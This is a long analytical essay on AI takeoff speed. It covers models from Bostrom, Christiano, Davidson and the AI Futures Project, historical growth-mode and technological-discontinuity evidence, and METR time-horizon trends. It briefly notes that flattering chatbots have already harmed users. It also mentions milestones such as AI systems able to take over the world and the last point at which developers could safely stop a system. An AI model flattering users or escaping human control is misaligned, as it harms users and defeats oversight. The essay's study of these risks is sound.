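Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving the system, whether by its developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of progress takes. Bostrom's takeoff starts when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence. It then passes a crossover, after which most of the machine's improvement comes from the machine's own work. It ends at strong superintelligence, which is far beyond the combined abilities of present-day humanity. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

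Suppose that people supply 4 units of effort and the system supplies A units, where A is the system's level, which starts at 1. If recalcitrance is 20, A at first grows by (4 + 1)/20, or 0.25, a year. The crossover comes when A reaches 4. The table shows the results if recalcitrance stays at 20, rises in proportion to A, or falls in proportion to 1/A.

| Recalcitrance | Time to the crossover | Time to A = 100 | Growth in the long run |
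| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises (20A) | 22 years | about 1,740 years | a straight line |
| Stays at 20 | 9 years | 61 years | exponential |
| Falls (20/A) | 4.6 years | 7.9 years | infinite after 8 years |

All three systems improve at the same speed on the first day. Once people's 4 units become negligible, the systems' growth exponents are 0, 1 and 2. In every row, AI comes to do most of the work of improving itself, so this crossover doesn't indicate whether an explosion follows.

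The formula is close to a definition. Anyone can divide the effort that went into a system by the progress it made and call the result recalcitrance, so no record of past progress could contradict the formula. It yields a prediction only when someone specifies how recalcitrance will change. No human-level machine existed on which to measure recalcitrance, but Bostrom thought it might well be low around that level, partly because more hardware or better data could quickly improve a system that already worked, and he considered an explosive takeoff likely.

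### Christiano's two doublings

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, defined slow takeoff in a way that people could test against published statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it roughly every 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Even in a slow takeoff, the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has.

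Paul Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that could transform the economy in a year, somebody will have built a slightly worse one, and companies will already be using it to make money. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies to this kind of argument that the slightly worse system may be nearly useless, just as a pile of uranium slightly below critical size is useless as a bomb.

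Both men expected growth to become extremely fast eventually. Christiano's slow takeoff leads to hyperbolic growth, and AISafety.info reports that he considers an intelligence explosion "very likely". If world output follows the hyperbolic curve with p = 2, each doubling takes half of the time left before the formula reaches infinity. The four-year doubling runs from eight years to four years before that date, and the first one-year doubling starts two years before it, so the takeoff counts as slow.

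With p = 4, the exponent for the speed of a comet falling towards the sun, the takeoff counts as fast instead. The four-year doubling starts 4.6 years before infinity and ends 0.6 years before it, so it is still under way when the first one-year doubling starts, 1.1 years before infinity. The dividing line between slow and fast is p = 3. Both curves are smooth, so Christiano's test measures how steeply growth accelerates, not whether it jumps. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* likewise warns that "continuous" does not have its mathematical meaning in this debate, since a continuous function can describe even a hard takeoff.

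The test also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. If a laboratory can replace each model before companies have learned to use it, AI could become superhuman while economic statistics barely change. The takeoff would then count as fast because of slow adoption, even if the technology improved in small steps.

### The distance and the rate

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, avoids this problem because it defines takeoff by what AI could do instead of what businesses do with it. In the report, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, and ends when it could automate all of them.

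Davidson's model treats the gap between AI that could do a fifth of all tasks and AI that could do every task as a distance. He measured it in effective compute, which is the amount of computing used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The more capable system might need about 10,000 times as much as the other. How long it takes to cross the gap depends on how fast spending grows and how fast chips and algorithms improve, and all three speed up as AI takes over part of the work behind them.

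For example, if effective compute grows tenfold every year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes four years. If AI's help makes each tenfold increase take a quarter less time than the one before, crossing the same gap takes 2.7 years, and crossing a 100-fold gap takes 1.75 years. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, and he gave roughly a one in four chance of less than one year.

The size of the gap was largely a judgement, since nobody had trained a system at either end of it. But under the model, a takeoff of a few weeks would require a tiny gap, an enormous rate of progress, or some of both. Yudkowsky and Christiano could in principle use the model to find out which of these they disagreed about.

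The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made a similar calculation for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario's takeoff starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the programming in AI research better and faster than the best engineers. The next stages are a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and finally general superintelligence. The project estimated how long people would need to reach each stage without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up research at each stage.

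| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up during the stage | Time with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | under 2 months |

The last column divides the second by the geometric mean of the two speed-ups. The total is about nine months for 118 years of human research, which matches a scenario that has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the year. If every speed-up were a fifth as large, the takeoff would last nearly four years. If the last stage would take people 950 years instead of 95, the total would be only about two years. The speed-ups therefore matter more than the century-long estimates, which look like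 the least plausible part of the table.

The project replaced this method in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the feedback month by month. In the model, AI first automates coding and then research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Takeoff is fastest if taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Eth and Davidson describe the same kind of race in terms of research returns.

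In their 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used another measure, the number of years of AI progress at the recent rate that would fit into a single year once AI automates AI research. They gave about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' progress within a year, and about 20 per cent for more than ten. This measure covers the size of the change as well as its speed, so it distinguishes a very fast burst that soon runs out of improvements from one that continues.

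### When "slow" arrives before "fast"

Christiano's use of the word "slow" also caused confusion. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, objected to the term in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. He had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time, but Christiano's version might reach superintelligence sooner than a fast one. If AI improves smoothly, people can use it early on to speed up AI research. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to that research until near the end, so progress until then depends on people.

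Arnold separated three properties that the labels combined. Duration is the time between two levels of capability, smoothness is whether AI gets from one to the other in small steps or large jumps, and the date is when it arrives. One commenter illustrated the difference between duration and date with a trip from Los Angeles to New York. Someone who leaves by car on Monday may arrive before someone who flies on Friday, but nobody would call driving faster. Another person replied that if a friend asks how soon you can be there, "fast" naturally means "soon", and that most people who ask about AI are asking how soon.

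Another commenter showed that a smooth takeoff can also be short and late. Suppose AI becomes transformative when a training run uses 3 × 10³³ operations and superintelligent when one uses 10³⁴. The second run needs just over three times as much computing as the first, so a steady increase in computing might close the gap in a year. But both figures are very large, so the first run might be far in the future. Similarly, a steady rise in benchmark scores doesn't show which score will let AI transform the economy.

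Arnold worried that policymakers would hear "slow takeoff" and think they had plenty of time. He gave no example of an official who had made this mistake, but some people had apparently drawn false comfort from the term. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel recalled hearing that Yudkowsky's view was science fiction and that Christiano's slow takeoff was the sensible alternative. But he remembered Christiano describing slow takeoff as the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would take a year and a half if the original took 150 years. Another commenter thought Christiano had expected something more like five to ten years.

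Authors also attach different durations to the same words. A six-month takeoff is hard by the Alignment Forum's definition, which allows minutes to months, but only moderate by Bostrom's, and it is far longer than Vinge's 100 hours. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a fast takeoff as lasting days or even hours, with as much progress every day as between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI released those models almost three years apart, so this would be roughly a thousandfold speed-up.

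Arnold suggested "smooth" and "sharp", or a return to "soft" and "hard". Others proposed "economic" and "atomic", or "hare" and "tortoise". One commenter preferred to ask whether power would end up with one company or many, since that was often why people cared about speed. Another thought that naming a takeoff after its mechanism involved too many assumptions, and suggested "rolling" for a smooth takeoff.

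Several people wanted numbers instead. The simplest suggestion was to state the unit of time, as in "a months-long takeoff". Another commenter proposed giving the years until transformative AI, then the further years until fully human-level AI, and then until superhuman AI. His own forecast from mid-2024 was 1.5/1/0.5, and a friend's was 4/2/0.1. Some people he talked to seemed to expect 20/80/never.

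| Forecast | Transformative AI | Human-level AI | Superhuman AI | Length of the last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5/1/0.5 | end of 2025 | end of 2026 | mid-2027 | 6 months |
| 4/2/0.1 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | summer 2030 | 5 weeks |
| 20/80/never | 2044 | 2124 | never | none |

The friend's takeoff finishes three years later, but its last step is about five times as fast, so people could call either forecast "faster" in conversation.

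Other replies suggested measuring the interval between events that matter for a particular decision. One interval runs from when AI triples the output of research staff to when it can replace the best human scientists. Another runs from when senior officials recognise the prospect of superintelligence to when a group of AI systems could take over the world. The second would measure how long governments have to act, though its start depends on who is in office as well as on what AI can do. All these proposals require people to recognise when the milestones have been reached, but they allow a forecast's error to be measured in months.

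### An aircraft with no cruising height

Takeoff is a short part of a flight. An airliner accelerates along the runway, lifts off, climbs to a planned height, levels off and eventually lands. It climbs more slowly as it gets higher, because its engines produce less thrust in thin air, and every type of aircraft has a ceiling above which it cannot climb. Rostow's take-off also leads to a steady state, in which the economy grows by a few per cent a year.

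AI takeoff has no agreed equivalent of an aircraft levelling off. Bostrom ends it at strong superintelligence and the Alignment Forum at the power to control civilisation, but both definitions compare AI with people, so they leave open whether AI then stops improving, continues at a steady rate or accelerates further. In the versions that worry people most, AI improves faster as it becomes more capable, whereas no aircraft can climb faster and faster for long. Ord expects a course more like a real flight, because it ends in a plateau. He does not say how high the plateau would be, and one far above human ability would not reassure people much.

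The comparison also leaves out the pilots' decision about whether to abort. Before each departure, they calculate a speed called V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. Once the aircraft passes V1, too little runway remains to stop, so they have to take off even if an engine has failed. The AI equivalent would be the last level of capability at which developers could still stop a system safely. Vinge's hard takeoff might pass that level before anyone noticed. The first of Altman and Brockman's proposed thresholds, the limit of people's ability to monitor the models, is the closest to such a level.

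## Whether past accelerations are a guide to AI

Pilots can calculate V1 because manufacturers have tested how each type of aircraft accelerates and brakes. Nobody has yet observed an AI takeoff, so anyone who forecasts one has to decide whether some earlier event resembles it closely enough to be useful. People who think that no event does often call AI "without precedent". The phrase can mean four different things:

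- AI has reached a level that no earlier machine reached.
- AI is improving, or soon will improve, at a rate that no earlier technology matched.
- AI improves through a mechanism that no earlier technology had.
- AI will have consequences unlike those of any earlier technology.

The claim about level is true but of little use to a forecaster, since anything that grows keeps reaching new highs. The other three can be true or false separately, so a good argument for one may not support the others. The shipping container transformed world trade although it was only a steel box of a standard size. The laser relied on a new mechanism, but it spread over several decades through ordinary products such as printers and disc players.

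### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the claims about rate and consequences. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They object that both hopeful and fearful accounts of AI treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

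They divide the life of a technology into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates in slides published by the World Bank. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters try these, for instance by making simple apps. Finally, organisations and habits adapt. Tests of a model's abilities cover only the first stage, and Narayanan sees a big gap between a capable model and a useful product.

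Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine, which drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved little. The large gains came from putting a small motor on each machine, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email*, drawing on a study by the economist Paul David, recounts that this change took decades, although it looks obvious in hindsight. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and passed half only around 1920.

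The gains from steam also came slowly. The IMF (2025) cites Crafts's finding that they arrived only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt's patent. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

These cases are good evidence about how long a technology takes to change the rest of the economy, but weaker evidence about how fast the technology itself improves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption also slows innovation, because developers learn from use. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, need years on real roads to discover rare dangers.

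*Lab vs. Life*, a critical essay on their paper, takes this to mean that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one. It also suggests that an AI that became superhuman at coding might get around this limit by acquiring general skills in the process, and then advance in other fields with little feedback from them. AI research itself is a further exception, because a company that finishes a new model can use it in its own laboratory the same day, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Slow adoption elsewhere may reduce the company's income and the variety of its data, but it doesn't stop the company from using each model to help develop the next.

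Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a threshold, and subtitled a May 2025 essay "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". If they are right, looking for a moment of takeoff is a mistake, because the effects of AI depend on what people do with it over many years.

Some readers took "normal" to mean predictable or mild. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replied in September 2025 that powerful technologies, including cars and social media, typically have unpredictable social effects. Chatbots that flatter their users had already caused harm that few people foresaw, while the wave of election manipulation that many had predicted had not come. In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar expected the label to cause "constructive misinterpretation" and thought this might even help it catch on.

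The reply makes the thesis more reasonable but harder to test. If fast adoption and slow adoption, or great harm and little harm, can all count as normal, no event could show that AI is abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor later accepted one limit to the thesis, agreeing in a November 2025 joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project that strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether such a system is near. A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay's forecast is wrong.

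### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, by contrast, thinks that sudden, large accelerations have happened before and might happen again. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) models estimates of world output going back two million years as a series of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the one before.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of the economy | Doublings of output |
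| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Hanson's model has a sharp transition from hunting to farming because the two competed for land and labour, and a gradual one from farming to industry because those two helped each other. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he explained the 2020 date by taking this to be a halfway stage on the way to doubling every 6.3 years.

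Hanson predicted the next mode by assuming it would speed up growth by about as much as an earlier one had. He took two speed-ups from the table and added a third by treating the growth of animal brains before humans as a separate mode. The three speed-ups implied doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which he called a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century.

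The precision of the forecast depends on the form of the model. Hanson also tried adding four exponentials. That version fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, but its predictions for the next doubling time ranged from about two and a half weeks to four years.

His preferred model has also been partly tested. It implied that the old and new parts of the economy would be equal in 2020, with world output doubling about every 12.5 years then and faster afterward. At recent growth rates, output takes about 23 years to double. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the model would have put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, but no new mode had begun by then.

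Hanson repeated the argument for a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He said that farming had sped growth up about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold, so an economy that doubled every 15 years would soon double in "a week to a month". His arithmetic is wrong, because dividing 15 years by 250 and 60 gives about three weeks and three months. A week to a month fits the 6.3-year doubling time in the earlier paper, but the real economy has never grown that fast.

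The article gives a reason to single out AI. Most inventions, including writing and computers, left the growth rate of their era unchanged. Farming, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one adds little to the whole, but wages make up about two-thirds of all income. Machines that could replace human labour would remove a shortage that affects every sector, and Hanson thought this could start a new growth mode even if the machines never became more intelligent than people.

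That argument is about mechanism and does not depend on the count of earlier growth modes, which is relevant only to the rate. Another 1998 paper by Hanson, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, modelled growth through the supply of and demand for investment capital. Under that model, historical trends implied that the switch to fast growth was about 150 years away.

### A single accelerating curve

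Other economists see a single curve rather than Hanson's series of steps. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for it, in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. He fitted this model to population estimates covering a million years. His estimates of p in the growth equation were between 2 and 2.2, close to the value in von Foerster's formula.

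Kremer also ran a test that did not depend on estimating when growth would become infinite. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further. Kremer's mechanism correctly predicted the order of the regions' technology by 1500, long after the people of Flinders Island had died out, although five regions are a small sample and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

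David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar curve to world output since 10,000 BC in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Earlier researchers had mostly fitted smooth curves. Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, with lasting effects, so a bad century can delay all later growth. His central estimate of p is 1.55, which means that each doubling of output takes, on average, about two-thirds as long as the one before.

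When Roodman started the model from the output of 2019, it gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output and a chance of about one in 10⁶⁹ that output would never become infinite. He had hoped that randomness would make an infinite future merely possible. These odds hold only inside the model, which he does not take literally. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account published the same year as the paper, he considers what the infinity might stand for and concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could end in an upsurge or a collapse. In one of his simulations, the economy uses up natural resources faster than they recover, and output starts to explode and then falls to zero.

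A commenter on a forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* was less troubled by the paradox and thought models of early growth naturally stop working at some point. Kremer had adjusted his own model to allow for a slowdown.

### The break since the 1960s

Growth in output, like growth in population, has fallen behind the accelerating curve. When Roodman used his model to predict each year's output from earlier data alone, every actual figure since 1990 was lower than predicted. In 1820, 1870 and 1913, output was higher than in almost all of the simulated paths. The model fits the twelve thousand years as a whole quite well, but it fails at both the industrial revolution and the recent past.

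The date at which Roodman's model predicts infinite world output has also moved, from 2031 with data up to 2000 to 2047 with data up to 2019. If output had followed a smooth version of the later curve, it would have risen by more than half between 2019 and 2025, and its growth rate would have reached about 8 per cent a year by 2025, compared with an actual rate of about 3 per cent.

Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation for the break. It starts from models in which new ideas become harder to find. In these models, a constant growth rate requires an exponentially growing population, so they give no reason to expect the growth rate to have risen since 1880. But the same models produce faster-than-exponential growth if extra output also leads to extra people, as it did for most of history. That link in Kremer's loop broke when families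 in richer countries began to have fewer children.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson asks whether world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. AI matters to that question because it might restore the link between output and ideas. If a company could use its income to add AI researchers as easily as farmers once used grain to raise more children, more output would again lead to more ideas. On this account, history shows that growth sped up while more output led to more people having ideas, and stopped speeding up when it no longer did. This does not show that another acceleration is due, but people can check whether AI meets the same condition.

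Roodman notes that income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9 to 0.7 per cent. He finds that economic models explain acceleration easily but produce steady growth only if the modeller assumes it, so he does not rule out that the last two centuries of steady growth are the exception.

Growth between past accelerations may not even have been exponential. In *Additive Growth* (2023), Thomas Philippon studied total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He found that it rises each year by roughly the same amount, rather than the same percentage, which means p = 0 in the growth equation. The yearly increase became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts of productivity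 also follow this pattern. If they are right, past accelerations were rare increases in slope between long periods of linear growth, which neither Hanson's exponentials nor Kremer's curve describes.

### When the product does the inventing

A third camp thinks these records are irrelevant because the inventors were human in every one of them. People used electricity but still had to design better generators themselves, whereas an AI that does research would improve itself, as Good argued in 1965. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage that calls recursive self-improvement the "sharpest break-with-the-past" of all the reasons for expecting a hard takeoff. The passage adds that human intelligence was itself a break with the past. This camp therefore has a precedent in the evolution of people from apes, but it is a single case and took hundreds of thousands of years.

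The mechanism also has partial precedents. Nineteenth-century engineers used lathes to make the parts of more accurate lathes, and chip designers have long used computers to design faster ones. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of invention by their effect on productivity. The light bulb raised output per hour while people were adopting it, and growth then returned to its old rate. The dynamo and the microscope had longer effects, the dynamo because it led to many further inventions and the microscope because it made research more productive. If AI is like the microscope, its mechanism has precedents going back to the seventeenth century.

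In all of these loops, a person had to carry each improvement into the next round. The claim that AI's mechanism is new becomes fully true only when AI does nearly all the research, and until then it is true only to a degree. Even a wholly new mechanism would not determine the rate of progress, which depends on research returns and on how long each round takes. In *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, Pethokoukis (2026) regards both the evidence for recursive self-improvement and its bottlenecks as real.

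### The argument over analogy and abstraction

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about whether the past can inform such a forecast at all. In "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes", a post responding to Hanson's growth modes, Yudkowsky argued that two things behave alike only if similar causes are at work in them, so a shared label or a similar-looking graph does not justify a prediction. Counting past cases works when one process keeps producing new examples. A student who has finished every essay the night before the deadline will probably do so again. Farming, industry and self-improving AI are not repeated products of one process, even if all three are called "growth modes".

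In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson rejected the choice between surface and depth. Any comparison leaves out some details, and a good one keeps those that matter for its purpose. Someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs to know its length and the mass of its head but not its colour, while someone deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm needs to know whether it conducts electricity. Hanson wrote that the creation of machine minds will certainly differ in detail from everything before it, but that the purpose of an abstraction is to let people learn about one thing from a different one. He thought that economists' studies of innovation and growth supplied the right abstractions. Yudkowsky preferred his own concept of optimisation, meaning the power of a process to reach unlikely outcomes that it aims for.

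This is close to Gentner's distinction between attributes and relations. Hanson and Yudkowsky differ less on the general point than their titles suggest. Both want the comparison to be based on causes, but they disagree about how to tell whether it is. Later in the debate, Hanson argued that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should trust concepts that have already worked on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that the familiar cases don't settle enough, because economists had tested their concepts in a world where human brains, which hardly change, did all the research. Several well-tested concepts lead to different answers once that is no longer true.

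Hanson's standard protects well against theories made up for the occasion, but his growth modes do not clearly meet it. Economists have tested ideas such as diminishing returns on thousands of firms and industries, but there have been too few changes of growth mode to test the assumption that one resembles the next. Yudkowsky's concept had even less of a track record, since he could not measure optimisation in any of the cases he discussed.

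### How often technologies jump

There are more cases to draw on if the question is narrowed to whether individual technologies have suddenly leapt ahead of their own trends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such technologies from at least 2015 to 2019, according to its *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019). It offered payments for examples, and *Discover* reported that the group ideally wanted each to come with a series of measurements over time, such as the energy released per kilogram of explosive.

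For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, whichever fitted better, and calculated how many years of progress at the old pace would have produced the same improvement. A jump of at least ten years counted as a discontinuity, and a jump of at least a hundred years counted as a large one. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be surprising.

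Grace (2020) reports that, across 38 trends, ten events caused large, robust jumps and another five caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years of progress. A further 48 events departed from trends that were too short or noisy for the departure to be remarkable. The events that caused large jumps include an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile, a new superconductor and nuclear weapons.

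Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That jump equalled roughly 5,600 years of earlier progress if the trend was exponential, or about 3 million years if it was linear. But the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the bombs were so expensive.

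Several jumps in one measure came when another measure crossed a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Someone tracking the range of aircraft could have seen this coming. AI could produce a similar surprise if a slow gain in reliability suddenly made it usable for a whole job.

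The steamship *Great Eastern* shows that how early an advance seems depends on the trend it is measured against. The ship was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, which made it some 400 years early on an exponential trend. But the sizes of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic growth did not continue. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and about four decades passed before anyone built a larger ship.

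The study is useful because it separates a jump in the rate of progress from the importance of the results. The *Great Eastern* was a huge jump and a commercial failure, while the researchers found no jump in the treatment of syphilis when penicillin arrived. A break in a graph of progress is therefore neither necessary for AI to have enormous consequences nor enough to show that it will.

Grace calculates that 32 per cent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and that such jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a trend's history. At that rate, a single trend has about a 1 per cent chance of such a jump in any given decade. This estimate is probably too high for technology in general, because people suggested many of the trends expecting to find jumps in them. It may be too low for the present, because most of the jumps came after 1800. The two AI trends in the study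 were fairly smooth. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and chess programs improved so steadily that a lead of four years stood out.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says that no argument it has seen justifies expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, though it considers the question open. Grace found that fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and that in fourteen of these such a change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation, but if it holds, a jump is often the start of a faster trend, which should worry people who are reassured by AI Impacts' view.

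### Choosing which cases to count

A forecaster who learns from past cases must first decide which cases belong together, a group statisticians call a reference class. AI belongs to many reference classes, and they imply incompatible forecasts. If it belongs with steam and electricity, it will take decades to transform the economy. If it belongs with farming and industry, output may one day double within weeks. If it belongs with Grace's 38 trends, a sudden leap in any one measure is unlikely. If it belongs with the evolution of the human brain, almost anything might follow. O'Reilly, writing about Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, compares the idea that AI is unprecedented to a map that has shaped investment and government policy and may be wrong. Relying on a single precedent calls for the same caution.

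A small class is also a weak guide to the next case. Suppose Hanson is right that each change of mode multiplies the growth rate by a number drawn from the same distribution. With two past values, 60 and 250, the next has a one in three chance of falling between them, and the same chance of falling below both or above both. With three past values, the chance of falling within their range rises to a half. These figures assume that another mode is coming and that the modes are not partly a product of the model he chose.

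The ancient figures are also weak. Hanson's estimate of half a million people in about 750,000 BC comes from a 1984 paper. Roodman multiplied the land area and population density stated in that paper and got 9.65 million. He wrote to the paper's author, who readily assumed that there was a mistake. Hanson's other early figure, for two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about the number of people who left descendants, which may be much smaller than the number alive. The 224,000-year doubling time of the hunting mode and the size of the jump to farming both depend heavily on these two figures.

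Historians of population have mostly adjusted one another's figures, so the fact that their estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent does not show that they are accurate. The most widely used figures come with the remark that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." One team whose estimates Roodman uses puts the uncertainty at 100 per cent for 10,000 BC, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 25 per cent for 1700.

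Estimates of early output add more guesswork. The economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, calculated income per person from population growth, based on a relationship he had observed mainly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. His method implied that average income rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000. Angus Maddison, the leading collector of such statistics, later estimated that it had fallen from $467 to $453.

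Errors in the historical figures affect some conclusions more than others. When Roodman multiplied or divided his oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller changes for later dates, the median date at which his model reached infinity stayed between 2043 and 2050. Growth has also plainly been faster in the last few centuries than in the ten thousand years before, whatever the exact numbers. But Roodman's results changed a great deal when he added three data points from before 10,000 BC. Starting from a million years ago, the model then gave humanity a 97.8 per cent chance of never taking off.

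A difference between AI and an earlier technology weakens the comparison only if the earlier pattern depended on the thing that has changed. Newness alone is not a reason to reject every comparison, because every technology, including the telegraph, was new in some respect. The factories took forty years because people had to work out new layouts, put up new buildings and retrain staff. AI would avoid that delay only where it could do this work itself and managers were willing to let it.

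## What measurements of AI progress show about its curve

Earlier technologies suggest conflicting forecasts, so another approach is to look at the curve AI itself has followed. Growth in a given measure is exponential if its doubling time stays constant, and faster than exponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the testing organisation METR introduced in March 2025 and explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls the longer a task takes humans. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half.

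The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. It also averages over uneven results. When its horizon stood at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks and published doubling times for several starting dates.

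| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later, as it would if growth were faster than exponential, but a single speed-up around 2024 would produce the same pattern. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent.

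A rough calculation shows that these data are too uncertain to establish whether the doubling time is getting shorter. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. The doubling time was 174 days between the first two models and 113 days between the last two. A hyperbola drawn through all three points has a growth exponent p of about 1.2 and reaches infinity in December 2027. But METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If the true value was 170, the second doubling time was 182 days and there was no acceleration.

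METR's estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not settle which curve fits better. Extended to the model's release in February 2026, the hyperbola gives a horizon of about 9 hours, and exponentials with doubling times of 113 and 174 days give about 8 and 7 hours. METR estimated 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours when Lee (2026) checked it for *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. He concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artefact.

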